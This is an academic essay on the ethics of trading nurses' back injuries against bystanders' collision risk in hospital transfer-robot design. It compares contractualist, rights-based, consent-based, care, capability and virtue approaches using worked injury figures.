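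The square root is an arbitrary choice. A logarithm, which favours the worse off more strongly, would raise the first ratio from 2.3 to about 5.2, but someone would have to justify the steeper curve. The designer must also avoid counting frailty twice. If a sick patient loses 30 points in a collision because her bones are brittle, the size of the loss already reflects her brittle bones, and the extra weight is for her being badly off to begin with. That weight depends on a person's condition, not on how the injury happened, so it gives bystanders no special protection. An injury to a healthy visitor whom the robot knocks down would count for less than an equal injury to an exhausted nurse whose back gives way.

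## What claims do the people exposed to the risk have?

In the transfer-robot case, nurses gain the most from a faster robot, and bystanders are the ones harmed in collisions. The yearly totals don't show how much is at stake for each person. Dividing each group's total by its size, 10,000 nurses or 100,000 bystanders, gives the average change in a person's risk compared with having no robots.

| Design | Fall in each nurse's yearly risk of a back injury | Rise in each bystander's yearly risk of a collision injury |
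|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 in 1,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Medium | 9 in 1,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| Fast | 12 in 1,000 | 20 in 100,000 |

Moving from Medium to Fast cuts each nurse's yearly risk by 3 in 1,000 and raises each bystander's by 14 in 100,000. A utilitarian adds up the injuries regardless of which group suffers them. Many other philosophers think each bystander has her own claim, which the hospital system doesn't meet just by lowering the total number of injuries.

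### Moving a risk to other people

Menon and Alexander hold that when a machine shifts risk from some people to others, its developers must explicitly justify the shift, even if the overall risk falls. They imagine a self-driving car that has fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it can't avoid hitting someone. Smaller people would then bear a disproportionate share of the remaining risk. Compulsory vaccination raises the same issue, since it reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people.

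The usual reason for demanding a separate justification is that people lead separate lives. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's observation that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels twice the pain. Similarly, no one person receives the whole benefit of the net reduction of 16 injuries when Fast replaces Medium. A person might sensibly accept a small risk of a collision to avoid a larger risk of a strained back, but here one person gets the benefit and another runs the risk. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, a theory that only maximises expected welfare makes no moral distinction between endangering oneself and endangering someone else for the same purpose.

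The separateness of persons doesn't show that the transfer is wrong, however, because nurses are separate people too. Fairness can favour moving the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.9 against 1), but someone could reasonably think it fairer to spread the danger. In the transfer-robot case, the nurses carry the concentrated risk. Without robots, each nurse's yearly risk of back injury is at least 12 in 1,000, since Fast prevents that much. A faster robot replaces part of that risk with a much smaller risk to each of many more people.

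### A right not to be endangered

A visitor has a right that the hospital not break her wrist. A right that the hospital do nothing to raise the chance of a break would be too strict, though it seems a natural extension. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a right this strict would make society impossible, because nobody could drive a car in a town where other people live. It would also rule out hospital trolleys, freshly mopped floors and Slow, which gives each bystander a 1 in 50,000 chance of injury a year.

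In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a rights-violating harm can be before imposing the risk no longer violates the person's rights. One answer is to set a limit, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, which would permit Slow and Medium and forbid Fast, whose risk is 1 in 5,000. Nozick thought that such a limit would fit badly with the tradition that takes rights seriously, in which stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is certain to happen can violate rights however small it is, it is hard to see why an uncertain harm should have to reach a minimum probability.

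Whether a design met a limit would also depend on how the hospital divided the exposure. Fast fails a limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to each year but passes the same limit applied to each month, although the robots and corridors are the same. Theories based on duties have a similar difficulty. A duty not to kill surely extends to actions that create a large risk of death, but it can't extend to every action that creates a tiny one. To draw the line, supporters of these theories seem to need probabilities and benefits, which the duty itself doesn't supply.

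Rights help to distinguish the parties' responsibilities. The manufacturer's robot causes the collisions, whereas the nurses hurt their backs doing work that the manufacturer didn't assign them. The manufacturer might therefore say that it owes bystanders protection from its machine and owes nurses, at most, help with an existing danger. The hospital system can't say this as easily, because it tells nurses to lift patients. If it buys Medium instead of Fast, it requires its nurses to do more of the lifting that injures them. It imposes risk on somebody whichever robot it chooses.

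### Risk as part of a fair exchange

Sven Ove Hansson replies to Nozick that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account of when they do begins with reciprocity. One driver may endanger another because the second may endanger the first in the same way, and both are better off being able to drive. In a complex society, people also have to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. Hansson holds that people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system for sharing risks and benefits, and she herself gains from that system. To be fair, the system may have to remove or compensate for the disadvantages that illness and disability bring. This matters in a hospital, where the people least able to avoid a robot are often the sickest.

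A patient may well benefit from the robots, for instance because her nurse isn't off work with a bad back, and a visitor might be a patient next year. But the choice of comparison can decide whether a robot meets the criterion. If the "system" is hospital care as a whole, nearly everyone is better off with it than without it, so all three robots pass. If the hospital has to justify the move from Medium to Fast separately, it must show that the extra speed gives the bystander something worth an extra risk of 14 in 100,000, such as a shorter wait to be moved.

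The second comparison is closer to what a bystander would want to know, but it is very strict, since few single decisions benefit everyone they endanger. A hospital could reasonably judge several decisions together. For example, bystanders might accept some risk from robots that protect nurses, while nurses accept tiresome hygiene rules that protect patients. The hospital would still have to check that the same people didn't lose every time.

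A regulator could also require the people who gain from a risk to share their gains. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, argues that regulators should permit a socially beneficial risky activity only if nobody can be expected to be worse off because of it. Regulators can ensure this by setting strict safety standards or by redirecting some of the benefits to those who would otherwise lose. The British regulator values an injury with a long absence from work at £45,600, so Fast's 20 collision injuries a year come to £912,000, or £9.12 per bystander. On the same price list, the back injuries that Fast prevents are worth about £6.1 million, so the hospital system could fund free parking for bystanders and still have a large net gain. Philosophers who agree that each person is owed a justification disagree about whether free parking is the right response to a broken hip.

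### What no one could reasonably reject

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, whether an act is right or wrong depends on whether it can be justified to each person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* defines an act as wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for general conduct that "no one could reasonably reject". People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so different people's objections can't be added together. An objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else more.

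*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates the test with a choice between killing Bob and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Bob has a very strong reason to reject a principle that permits killing him, while each of the others has only a weak reason to reject one that forbids it. Contractualists don't add those weak reasons together. A utilitarian would add up the discomforts, and would have to kill Bob if enough people would suffer them.

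People can have reasons to reject a rule that don't concern their welfare. A patient could reject a rule that robots give way to private patients but make everyone else wait, even if waiting did her no harm, because the rule treats her as less important. But contractualists consider what anyone in a certain position would generally have reason to want, so they don't give weight to every personal quirk. A visitor could seriously object that the robot might knock him over, but not that he hates its colour.

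The hospital system knows that Fast will probably injure some visitors, but not which ones. If it knew which visitor would be injured, it could compare her complaint with a single nurse's. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a visitor's complaint by the risk she faces beforehand or by the injury that someone will suffer afterwards.

### Complaints judged beforehand

The philosopher Johann Frick argues for judging complaints beforehand, or "ex ante". On this view, a complaint about a possible harm is weaker than one about a certain harm, in proportion to how unlikely the harm is. Frick's main example, which Rüger recounts, concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. If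 life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, the first vaccine offers each child 8 and the second an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one particular child would choose the second, whichever child it was. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctor can tell each family that the second vaccine was the best choice for their child when the decision had to be made.

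Nobody can say that to a bystander about Fast, unless its speed benefits her too. The interests of nurses and bystanders conflict from the start, so the hospital system has to compare the strongest complaint on each side. If a collision injury is w times as bad as a back injury, a bystander's complaint against replacing Medium with Fast has a strength of 14w in 100,000. A nurse's complaint against staying with Medium has a strength of 3 in 1,000, or 300 in 100,000. The bystander's complaint is stronger only if w is greater than 300/14, or about 21.

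If we compare individual complaints, the break-even weight is about 21, ten times the 2.1 or so that we get by adding up the injuries. This is because there are ten times as many bystanders as nurses and their numbers no longer count. So a theory meant to protect individuals from being outweighed by a total gives these bystanders less protection than the total does. Suppose a collision injury is five times as bad as a back injury. Fast then prevents 30 back injuries but causes extra collision injuries as bad as 70 back injuries. The total counts against Fast, but the comparison of complaints favors it, because each bystander's complaint is less than a quarter as strong as each nurse's.

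Frick recognises a problem of this kind in another example, in which a company can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner who will otherwise die, or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent. Judged beforehand, Jones's claim is much the strongest, even though the safety work would be expected to save two lives. If there were 1,000 other miners, however, the safety work would be expected to save 20. Frick concedes that judging complaints beforehand "goes too far" in such a case, and that other principles, which take account of the total loss of life, are needed. Rüger objects that a theory that needs other principles to correct it whenever its results look wrong may have little left to contribute.

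The figure of 21 also holds only if every bystander has the average exposure. A long-stay patient with 20 times that exposure would see her yearly risk rise by 280 in 100,000. Her complaint would be stronger than an average nurse's if a collision injury were more than about 7 per cent worse than a back injury. Some nurses also lift more than average, and their complaints would be based on a risk difference of more than 300 in 100,000. A designer who judges complaints beforehand therefore needs to know how the risks vary within each group. The answer might be to run Fast in the surgical wing and slow it down on the long-stay wards.

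But this creates a reason not to study where the robots hit people, because without that information each long-stay patient seems to have only the average complaint. Rüger illustrates the problem with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He can either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass would crack and leave each occupant slightly but permanently disfigured. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. On Rüger's figures, shooting at the weak box then gives each hostage an expected welfare of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52. Judged by these prospects, the villain should now shoot at the weak box, even though each option would cause the same injuries as before and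 only the information has changed.

Frick's account puts some limit on using ignorance as an excuse. The justification Frick would offer each child refers to reasonable limits on the cost of finding out more about that child's case, so a hospital could hardly use it to excuse skipping an inexpensive study of its corridors. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer suggests discounting complaints by the objective risk to each person instead of by what anyone happens to know. A patient beside a busy corridor would then have a strong complaint whether or not the hospital had counted the collisions. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist at the level of physics. If they don't, it is unclear what the hospital should discount by.

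People also differ in how much they dislike risk. Scharding (*Contractualism and risk preferences*, 2021) argues that some could therefore reasonably reject the thresholds set by judging beforehand. A cautious visitor might regard an extra risk of 14 in 100,000 as more than 14 times as bad as an extra risk of 1 in 100,000. This wouldn't necessarily favour the slower robot, since a cautious nurse could weigh her risk of back injury the same way.

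### Complaints judged afterwards

Scanlon originally preferred to judge complaints afterwards, or "ex post", though he has since moved towards Frick's position. On the ex post view, if it is foreseeable that somebody will get hurt, the hospital system should give the complaint that person will have its full strength now, even though nobody can yet name her.

In the transfer-robot case, every design leaves somebody badly hurt. Leaving the robots in their crates spares the bystanders, but 120 nurses suffer back injuries that Fast would have prevented. The conclusion depends on how the worst injuries on the two sides compare.

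If the harms to the nurses and the bystanders are about equally bad, their strongest complaints balance. Scanlon then allows numbers to break the tie, although some contractualists disagree. In Endörfer's example, one person will die if ambulances may ignore ordinary traffic rules, and two will die if they may not. Letting ambulances ignore the rules is justifiable because otherwise the second patient's life would make no difference to the decision. By the same reasoning, Fast is the best design because the 30 nurses it protects outnumber the 14 bystanders it injures.

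If a collision injury is much worse than any back injury, the number of people injured does not affect the verdict. The injured bystander has the strongest complaint against all three designs, and only having no robots avoids it. The verdict therefore changes from Fast to no robots, and Medium is never the best choice. A contractualist could support Medium by weighting and adding up comparable but unequal injuries, but that would bring back much of the utilitarian calculation.

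The difficulty is greater when the harm is death. Suppose one in 40 collision injuries is fatal and the robots run for ten years. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 with Slow, 1.5 with Medium and 5 with Fast, so the chance of at least one death is about 39, 78 and 99 per cent. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only when the chance that someone will suffer it is near 100 per cent. That would give a full complaint against Fast but not against Slow. But if the manufacturer sold 100,000 Slow robots instead of 1,000, a death would be practically certain and there would be a full complaint against Slow too, although no bystander's own risk had changed. Rüger thinks that those who judge afterwards should take such probabilities into account instead of treating the expected result as certain. That would make the change more gradual, but they would then need a rule for how much a 39 per cent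 chance counts.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares firing a revolver at a person, with one of its six chambers loaded, to destroying a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would choose the box, because we owe a justification to the person in front of the gun, while the box may contain nobody to whom we owe one. A robot could face a similar choice if it had to swing its arm either past a patient in bed or through a curtained bay that might be empty. But if someone is in the bay, they will be hurt just as badly as the patient would be, so the distinction seems a weak reason for swinging the arm that way. It would be better to design the robot to check behind the curtain first.

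### Compensation and the uncompensated victim

Judging afterwards rules out fewer risks if injured people are compensated. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm to debris falling from an aeroplane. Each of the ten million people in his position had a one in a million chance of such an injury, so somebody was almost certain to suffer it. Jeb resembles a visitor who gains nothing from the hospital's robots. If the airlines pay him enough to make him no worse off than he would have been without air travel, he no longer has the strongest complaint, and people who want to fly can justify air travel to him.

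Compensation has limits. Nobody can compensate a dead visitor, and an elderly patient who can no longer live alone after a fall may value her independence more than any payment. Compensation may also be too heavy a burden on those who have to pay it. Paying for damage also doesn't by itself entitle people to endanger others. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone fire a revolver with five rounds in six chambers at a stranger's legs, provided that they pay for the damage. However much she was paid, the stranger could reject this rule because of how it treats her.

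Those who judge claims only beforehand have more trouble explaining why Jeb should get the money. In Endörfer's example, it would take $500,000 to make up for his injury. For each person under the flight path, $0.50 paid beforehand has the same expected value as a promise of that compensation. A person who cared only about expected value would therefore have to prefer $1 beforehand, and the airlines could then give Jeb nothing more for the loss of his arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

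Frick's supporters could answer that we have a general duty to help injured people. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty requires help equal to full compensation, judging afterwards would permit flying too, so judging beforehand loses its main advantage. If it covers only emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he needs to be. The objection also applies to the hospital's free parking. The hospital system could hardly tell a visitor with a broken hip that the £9.12 it gave each bystander had already settled her claim. How it insures and treats the people its robots injure therefore affects which robot it can justify buying.

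Judging beforehand seems better suited to setting general policies than to deciding what to do to a person in plain view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases devised by Frances Kamm. In one, a city lets ambulances speed when doing so saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. In the other, it forbids drivers to brake for a pedestrian they can see if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, even though the numbers are the same. A robot designer could likewise defend a higher speed limit by its benefits to nurses, but could not defend software that, to avoid delaying a lift, drives the robot into a visitor its camera has detected.

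### Consent

Consent would answer many of these complaints. A nurse who understands the risks of working beside a robot and freely accepts them has less to complain about than a visitor who never knew of them. But if the hospital system needed everyone's actual consent, the result would be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a society of stalemates", because any one of 100,000 bystanders could veto the robots and any one of 10,000 nurses could veto going without them.

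Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to in an imaginary situation. John Harsanyi imagined them choosing a social order as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Each would have a 1 in 11 chance of being a nurse and a 10 in 11 chance of being a bystander. They would prefer Fast to Medium if w were below about 2.1, the same result as adding up the injuries. John Rawls gave the choosers no probabilities and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. If the worst position is that of a badly injured bystander, his reasoning suggests having no robots. The dispute over how to weigh the injuries thus becomes a dispute over what the imaginary choosers know, and their agreement isn't consent from anyone in the corridor.

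Real information and choices still matter. Menon and Alexander note that the people exposed to an autonomous machine often don't know the principles that govern its behaviour, and suggest that in some fields an explanation of those principles should be part of the product's certification. Scanlon values choice because people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on how they respond. In his example, city officials who have to remove hazardous waste warn residents to stay indoors. A resident who ignores clear warnings and climbs the barriers to look bears responsibility for the result.

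The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a variation in which officials could remove the waste secretly. Fewer people would get hurt, since the warnings attract the curious, but those who were hurt would have had no chance to protect themselves. Contractualists still prefer the public warning, because secrecy fails to treat people as responsible adults. A hospital should similarly tell visitors about its robots, even if the news frightens some of them, and mark the lanes the robots use. But a warning gives a person a useful choice only if she can act on it. A visitor may be able to take another corridor, but a patient strapped to a stretcher can't, and a confused patient may not understand the sign. The hospital has to reduce the danger to these patients directly.

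### Equal improvements or equal risks

When it is impossible to get everyone's consent, a designer can at least aim to distribute risk fairly. Menon and Alexander describe two ways to do this, which they call risk profiles. Under "fairness in improvement", designers try to reduce every risk by a similar amount. Under "fairness in outcome", they try to bring all the risks to a similar level, so they work on the most serious first.

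Suppose a robot injures 20 people in collisions and drops 5 patients each year, the two kinds of accident are equally bad, and the engineers can prevent six accidents a year in total. Under fairness in improvement, they would prevent three of each, leaving 17 collisions and 2 drops. Under fairness in outcome, they would prevent six collisions, leaving 14 collisions and 5 drops. Fairness in outcome may therefore do nothing about the smaller risk, whereas fairness in improvement reduces both.

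Both profiles compare kinds of accident, not people. A robot might have equally low risks of collisions, drops and crushed fingers and still impose all three on the same frail patients. If a designer applied the profiles to people, they would lead to opposite conclusions about Fast. Fairness in improvement would count against every robot, since the nurses' risk falls while the bystanders' rises. Fairness in outcome would depend on the risk that remains. If nurses suffered 200 back injuries a year without robots, each nurse would still have a yearly risk of 8 in 1,000 with Fast, which is 40 times a bystander's 20 in 100,000. Unless a collision injury were more than 40 times as bad as a back injury, the nurses would remain worse off and Fast would be the fairest of the three.

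Menon and Alexander expect developers to combine and adapt the profiles, and don't say that either is always right. They also expect developers to defend the result in an "ethics case", a written argument that accompanies a machine's safety case. Developers would have to name the profile, explain why it suits the place where the machine will work, and show that the design decisions follow it. A hospital system that bought Fast would then have to cite more than the fall in total injuries. It would have to explain why it compared the remaining risks when the bystanders, who started with no risk from robots, would have preferred to compare the changes in risk.

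## What do care ethics, virtue ethics and the capability approach add?

Most lifts injure nobody, so they don't appear in the injury figures for Slow, Medium and Fast. But an unhurt patient may still feel that the hospital handled her like cargo, or may have waited all afternoon for someone to get her out of bed. Care ethics is about how people treat those who depend on them. The capability approach is about what a person is really able to do and be, and virtue ethics is about the character and judgement of decision-makers. Supporters of each have tried to turn it into a method for designers.

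### What makes a lift good care

The political theorist Joan Tronto describes care as a process with four stages, each guided by a moral value. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) describes these stages as caring about someone, which requires attentiveness; caring for them, which requires responsibility; giving the care, which requires competence; and receiving it, which involves responsiveness. When a hospital patient is lifted, attentiveness means noticing that she needs to move, and responsibility means taking on the job. Competence means moving her well, and responsiveness means checking from her reaction whether the move met her need.

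Aimee van Wynsberghe's *Understanding the complexity of care in context* builds a design method called care-centred value-sensitive design on these four elements. The designer first describes how people carry out a practice such as lifting in a particular place, and how each element appears in that practice. The designer then describes the robot and works out how the elements would change once people used it.

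Van Wynsberghe applies the method to three machines. One is an ordinary mechanical lift that a nurse controls with a remote. RI-MAN, from the Riken institute in Japan, is a robot that lifts patients by itself. HAL, from the company Cyberdyne, is a powered exoskeleton that the nurse wears to take some of the weight. The table shows who supplies each element.

| Element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
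|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Nurse, who also has to watch the remote | Robot | Nurse and patient together |
| Responsibility | Nurse and lift | Robot | Nurse and robot |
| Competence | Lift, though it has no social skill | Robot | Nurse and robot |
| Responsiveness | Nurse | Robot | Nurse and patient together |

In the mechanical lift, the patient hangs too high for eye contact while the nurse looks at the remote. RI-MAN removes human contact, and van Wynsberghe asks whether a patient who has put her trust in the robot will still trust the nurse later. Trust in the nurse affects whether patients are honest about their symptoms and take their medication. Van Wynsberghe therefore favours HAL in hospitals and nursing homes, but thinks RI-MAN may have a place in a patient's own home.

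The argument about trust is partly a prediction, so a consequentialist could test it and count the result among the other consequences. Care ethics is useful here because it leads the designer to look for an effect that accident reports wouldn't show. It is less useful for deciding how much that effect matters. A nurse in an exoskeleton still does part of the lifting, so HAL might prevent fewer back injuries than RI-MAN, and the four elements don't show how many more injuries the extra trust would justify.

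On van Wynsberghe's reasoning, the manufacturer in the transfer-robot case could put the controls where the nurse can face the patient, keep the patient low enough for eye contact, and have the robot pause before each lift so that the patient can say if she isn't ready. If a lift takes three minutes, a ten-second pause means about 5 per cent fewer lifts in a shift. If the number of injuries prevented falls in proportion, Medium would prevent about 85 back injuries a year instead of 90. Care ethics explains why the pause is valuable, but the manufacturer would still have to judge whether it is worth about 5 more back injuries a year.

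### Care ethics at a robotics firm

*From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) called the care-centred method widely acclaimed but reported no known empirical study that had followed it. Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, tried it at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch company that had moved from nuclear and remote-control robotics into healthcare. The robot was Tiago, a commercial machine with wheels and arms, and its task was to carry supplies through corridors without disturbing the people in them.

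Landuyt, who was writing an engineering thesis at Delft, followed the method while developing Tiago's navigation software and treated each point where the work got stuck as a finding. The thesis draws on interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers and on a later study in which 20 people compared two navigation programs. Landuyt initially thought engineers might need stricter ethical rules, but found that they already wanted to help patients and lacked the tools to do it. One engineer said of patients' experience, "Because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account."

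Engineers and nurses used the same words for different things. One engineer understood attentiveness as a trigger, such as a sensor that sends an alarm when a patient leaves the bed, while nurses meant reading a person's body and mood. A nurse wanted "care with the coffee included", but an engineer considered that kind of exchange nice to have but secondary. To connect the two vocabularies, Landuyt adapted van de Poel's diagram, in which each value leads to a norm and each norm to a technical requirement. For example, responsiveness led to the norm that people should be able to tell from the robot's movement where it is going, and then to a requirement for software that uses the robot's path to signal this. Engineers can build such software, but a patient who can predict a robot's path may still not feel that anyone has listened to her.

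Landuyt also found that the care-centred method covers describing a robot and evaluating it, but gives no guidance for the months of programming in between. During those months, engineers make moral choices without noticing. Tiago's new software generated 250 possible paths every twentieth of a second and scored each one. The code Landuyt inherited gave a weight of 11 to keeping to one side of a person and 2 to progress towards the goal, and nobody could change either weight without editing the program. Landuyt concludes that the code made politeness 5.5 times as important as efficiency.

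That conclusion goes too far, because the ratio depends on the units. If the programmer had measured progress in centimetres instead of metres, a weight of 0.02 would have produced the same behaviour, and politeness would have seemed to count 550 times as much as progress. But the numbers affected how the robot treated people, and nobody had discussed them. Landuyt's remedy was a development procedure in which engineers record such settings as ethical decisions. For example, Tiago could slide sideways, which was efficient but left people unable to guess where it would go next. Landuyt made it turn before moving off and limited it to 0.4 metres per second.

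Participants watched videos of the new software and of a standard navigation program. Those from hospitals mostly preferred the standard program in ordinary corridors because it kept to its lane, and they often found the new one erratic or inefficient. Those from elderly care preferred the new program, which moved aside for people, and saw the standard program's stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity. Both groups preferred the new program in an emergency. The study had only 20 participants, so it can't show how common these preferences are, but it shows that the same movement can seem competent in a hospital and uncaring in elderly care.

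The care-centred method gave Landuyt no way to decide which group was right. The thesis instead offers an evaluation procedure that produces separate guidelines for hospitals and care homes. This is sensible when the buildings are separate, but it doesn't settle what a robot should do on a hospital ward full of elderly patients. The robot also often came within 45 centimetres of people when running the new program, while with the standard one it generally kept further away in the busy corridor. A robot can therefore seem considerate and still pass close enough to hit someone, so the manufacturer shouldn't treat patients' approval as evidence of safety.

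### What a patient is able to do

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach because income and possessions are poor measures of how well someone's life is going. For example, a blind person and a sighted person need different resources to have the same opportunities. Sen proposed looking at human capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value. A functioning is what a person actually does or is. Being able to travel is a human capability, and travelling is a functioning.

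What someone can do with a resource depends on conversion factors, as Sen's followers call them. These may be personal (such as strength), social (such as a ward's rules) or environmental (such as the width of a door). A transfer robot with a call button lets a patient with a broken leg get up when she likes. It is much less useful to a patient who can't move her hands after a stroke, unless the designer adds another way to call it. Naomi Jacobs's *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* describes a similar failure in cars. Women tend to sit further forward than the standard position engineers design for, so they are more likely to be injured in a crash. A robot trained to recognise only standing people on camera could endanger patients in wheelchairs in the same way.

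The capability approach also changes how a designer assesses an injury. The designer would ask what the injured person can no longer do, as well as how much pain she feels and how long she is off work. A broken wrist may hurt a healthy visitor badly but barely limit what she can do a year later, while a broken hip may leave an elderly patient unable to live alone. A back injury may prevent a nurse from working or from picking up her child. A collision injury could therefore count for more or less relative to a back injury, depending on what each person can no longer do.

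Robot capability gains weight in the same way when it extends human capability. The only benefit of Fast included in the injury figures is the prevention of nurses' back injuries. Suppose its speed also lets patients get up when they choose instead of when a nurse is free, and the designer values this freedom as much as preventing another 40 back injuries a year. Fast's advantage over Medium then rises from 30 back injuries to the equivalent of 70, while it still causes 14 more collision injuries. The break-even value of w, the number of back injuries that one collision injury counts as, rises from about 2.1 to 5, so a designer who sets w at 3 should now choose Fast over Medium.

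Counting both the patients' freedom and the nurses' health isn't double counting, because they are different effects on different people. But the 40 is the designer's own judgement, because the capability approach gives a reason to include the patients' freedom but doesn't determine its size. The gain could also be zero if Medium already lets every patient get up when she asks, since a faster robot would then give her no further opportunity of that kind.

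### A list of minimums or a public discussion

Martha Nussbaum made the capability approach more specific. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she derives ten central human capabilities from the requirements of human dignity and holds that a constitution should guarantee them to everyone up to a threshold. These capabilities include good health, bodily integrity, respectful relationships with others, play, and control over one's surroundings.

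Jacobs takes this list as the starting point for design, partly to meet the demand that value-sensitive design adopt an ethical theory. Designers and stakeholders choose the relevant items and specify what each means in the setting. They identify the conversion factors, translate the human capabilities into technical requirements, and test prototypes with the people affected. *Creating Digital Health Technology for Gender Equity* (2025) starts such a project with the questions of which human capabilities the technology should expand and for whom. Jacobs considers a design inadequate, and possibly unjust, if it leaves some intended users below the minimum for a relevant human capability. A transfer robot that couldn't lift very heavy patients might fail in this way even if it injured nobody.

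Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, reject this starting point because they think a philosopher's list is paternalistic and too rigid to fit every society. They prefer Sen's version, in which people decide through public discussion which human capabilities matter. Jacobs can reply, in part, that Nussbaum kept the items abstract so that citizens could specify them, and regards the list as open to revision. Designers can also change it in response to interviews, as two researchers on disadvantage have done. In practice, the two versions may therefore differ mainly over what happens when a discussion goes wrong. If a hospital's staff and visitors agreed to keep confused patients in bed so that robots could move faster, Jacobs could object that the patients had fallen below a minimum. Cenci and Cawthorne would have to find a fault in the discussion, for example that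 nobody had spoken for the patients.

Cenci and Cawthorne's own example is a drone that carried blood samples between the Peruvian city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea. It was meant to cut the time to a diagnosis from between two and twenty-eight hours to a few hours. They worked out how to redesign it using the declared values of its operator, WeRobotics. An internal combustion engine would make the drone twice as fast but worse for the environment than the electric original. They could choose the engine only after adding a rule that ranked health first, economic welfare second and the environment third. Value-sensitive design hadn't supplied that rule, and nobody had asked the villagers, some of whom earned their living from the boats that the drone would replace.

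Cenci and Cawthorne want such rankings to come from workshops where residents, officials and engineers discuss their reasons face to face. They regard numerical weights as arbitrary and expect the discussion to produce a shared order of values. It may not, because people who understand one another can still want different things. An order of values would also be too crude for choosing between robots, since a workshop that put bystanders' safety strictly first would have to reject even Slow.

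The workshop would do better to compare the robots themselves. If nurses, patients and visitors discussed the injury figures, considered only injuries and chose Medium, their choice would imply that a collision injury counts as much as about 2.1 to 7.5 back injuries. This would give a range of weights without anyone having to propose a number. Engineers could also tell them at once whether a design they wanted was feasible, which Cenci and Cawthorne consider one of the main advantages of including engineers. But the range would be only as good as the discussion, which would leave out patients too ill to attend, who are among those most exposed to the robots.

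### The judgement of a good designer

Virtue ethics begins with character. Jacobs's *Value Sensitive Design & the Virtues* adopts the philosopher Shannon Vallor's account, in which virtues are states of character, such as honesty, courage and patience, that people have to cultivate and that lead them to act well reliably. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person also needs practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation, which comes with experience and can't be reduced to rules.

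A designer with practical wisdom would treat the injury figures as a starting point. She might spend a night on a ward and see that nurses leave the robot in a cupboard when they are in a hurry, so it prevents fewer back injuries than estimated. She would notice if a crash test had used a dummy the size of a healthy man. She would also know her own weaknesses, such as a love of fast machines or a reluctance to contradict her manager. Practical wisdom also includes the skill of acting on good intentions. The engineers at Heemskerk meant well, but that was not enough to get patients' experience into the software.

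None of this determines a weight, since two experienced and honest designers could study the same ward and recommend different robots. Hearing that a wise person had chosen Slow also wouldn't help a nurse with an injured back, who would want to know the reasons and check them. Practical wisdom is more convincing as a guide to finding and weighing reasons than as a reason in itself.

Some proposals apply virtue to the people who use a technology as well as those who design it. Vallor lists twelve virtues for life with modern technology, including humility, empathy, care, justice and perspective. Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn suggest that designers should shape a practice instead of just a machine. They borrow Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that a practice has internal goods, which people achieve only by doing the practice well. For a nurse, internal goods might include a patient's relief at being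 lifted gently, whereas her salary is an external good.

Jacobs illustrates the proposal with military drone pilots. Reijers and Gordijn began with the pilots' own accounts of their work and drew standards of excellence from them, such as keeping different parts of life separate and taking responsibility for a decision to strike. They then matched these standards to virtues. For the virtue of perspective, they recommended teaching pilots political philosophy, without changing the drone, so that a pilot might refuse a mission that conflicted with his idea of a good political community.

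A hospital could similarly have every nurse be lifted by the robot before using it on anyone else. That might teach empathy more effectively than a manual, and it would cost very little. But training comes last in the order of protective measures, so designing for virtue is a poor substitute for an inherently safer robot. It may still improve the many lifts in which nothing goes wrong.

### When the items on a list conflict

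A common objection to all three theories is that the conflict between safety and capability reappears among the values each one lists. In care ethics, attentiveness is a reason to lift a patient slowly, while responsibility for the next patient is a reason to lift quickly. A fast robot may give patients more control over their day but put their bodily integrity at greater risk, and Nussbaum counts both among the human capabilities. In virtue ethics, empathy may lead a designer to focus on the visitor who lies injured on the floor, and justice may lead her to focus on the larger number of nurses whose injuries nobody sees. A theory that lists several values without ranking them therefore seems not to help the designer set the weights.

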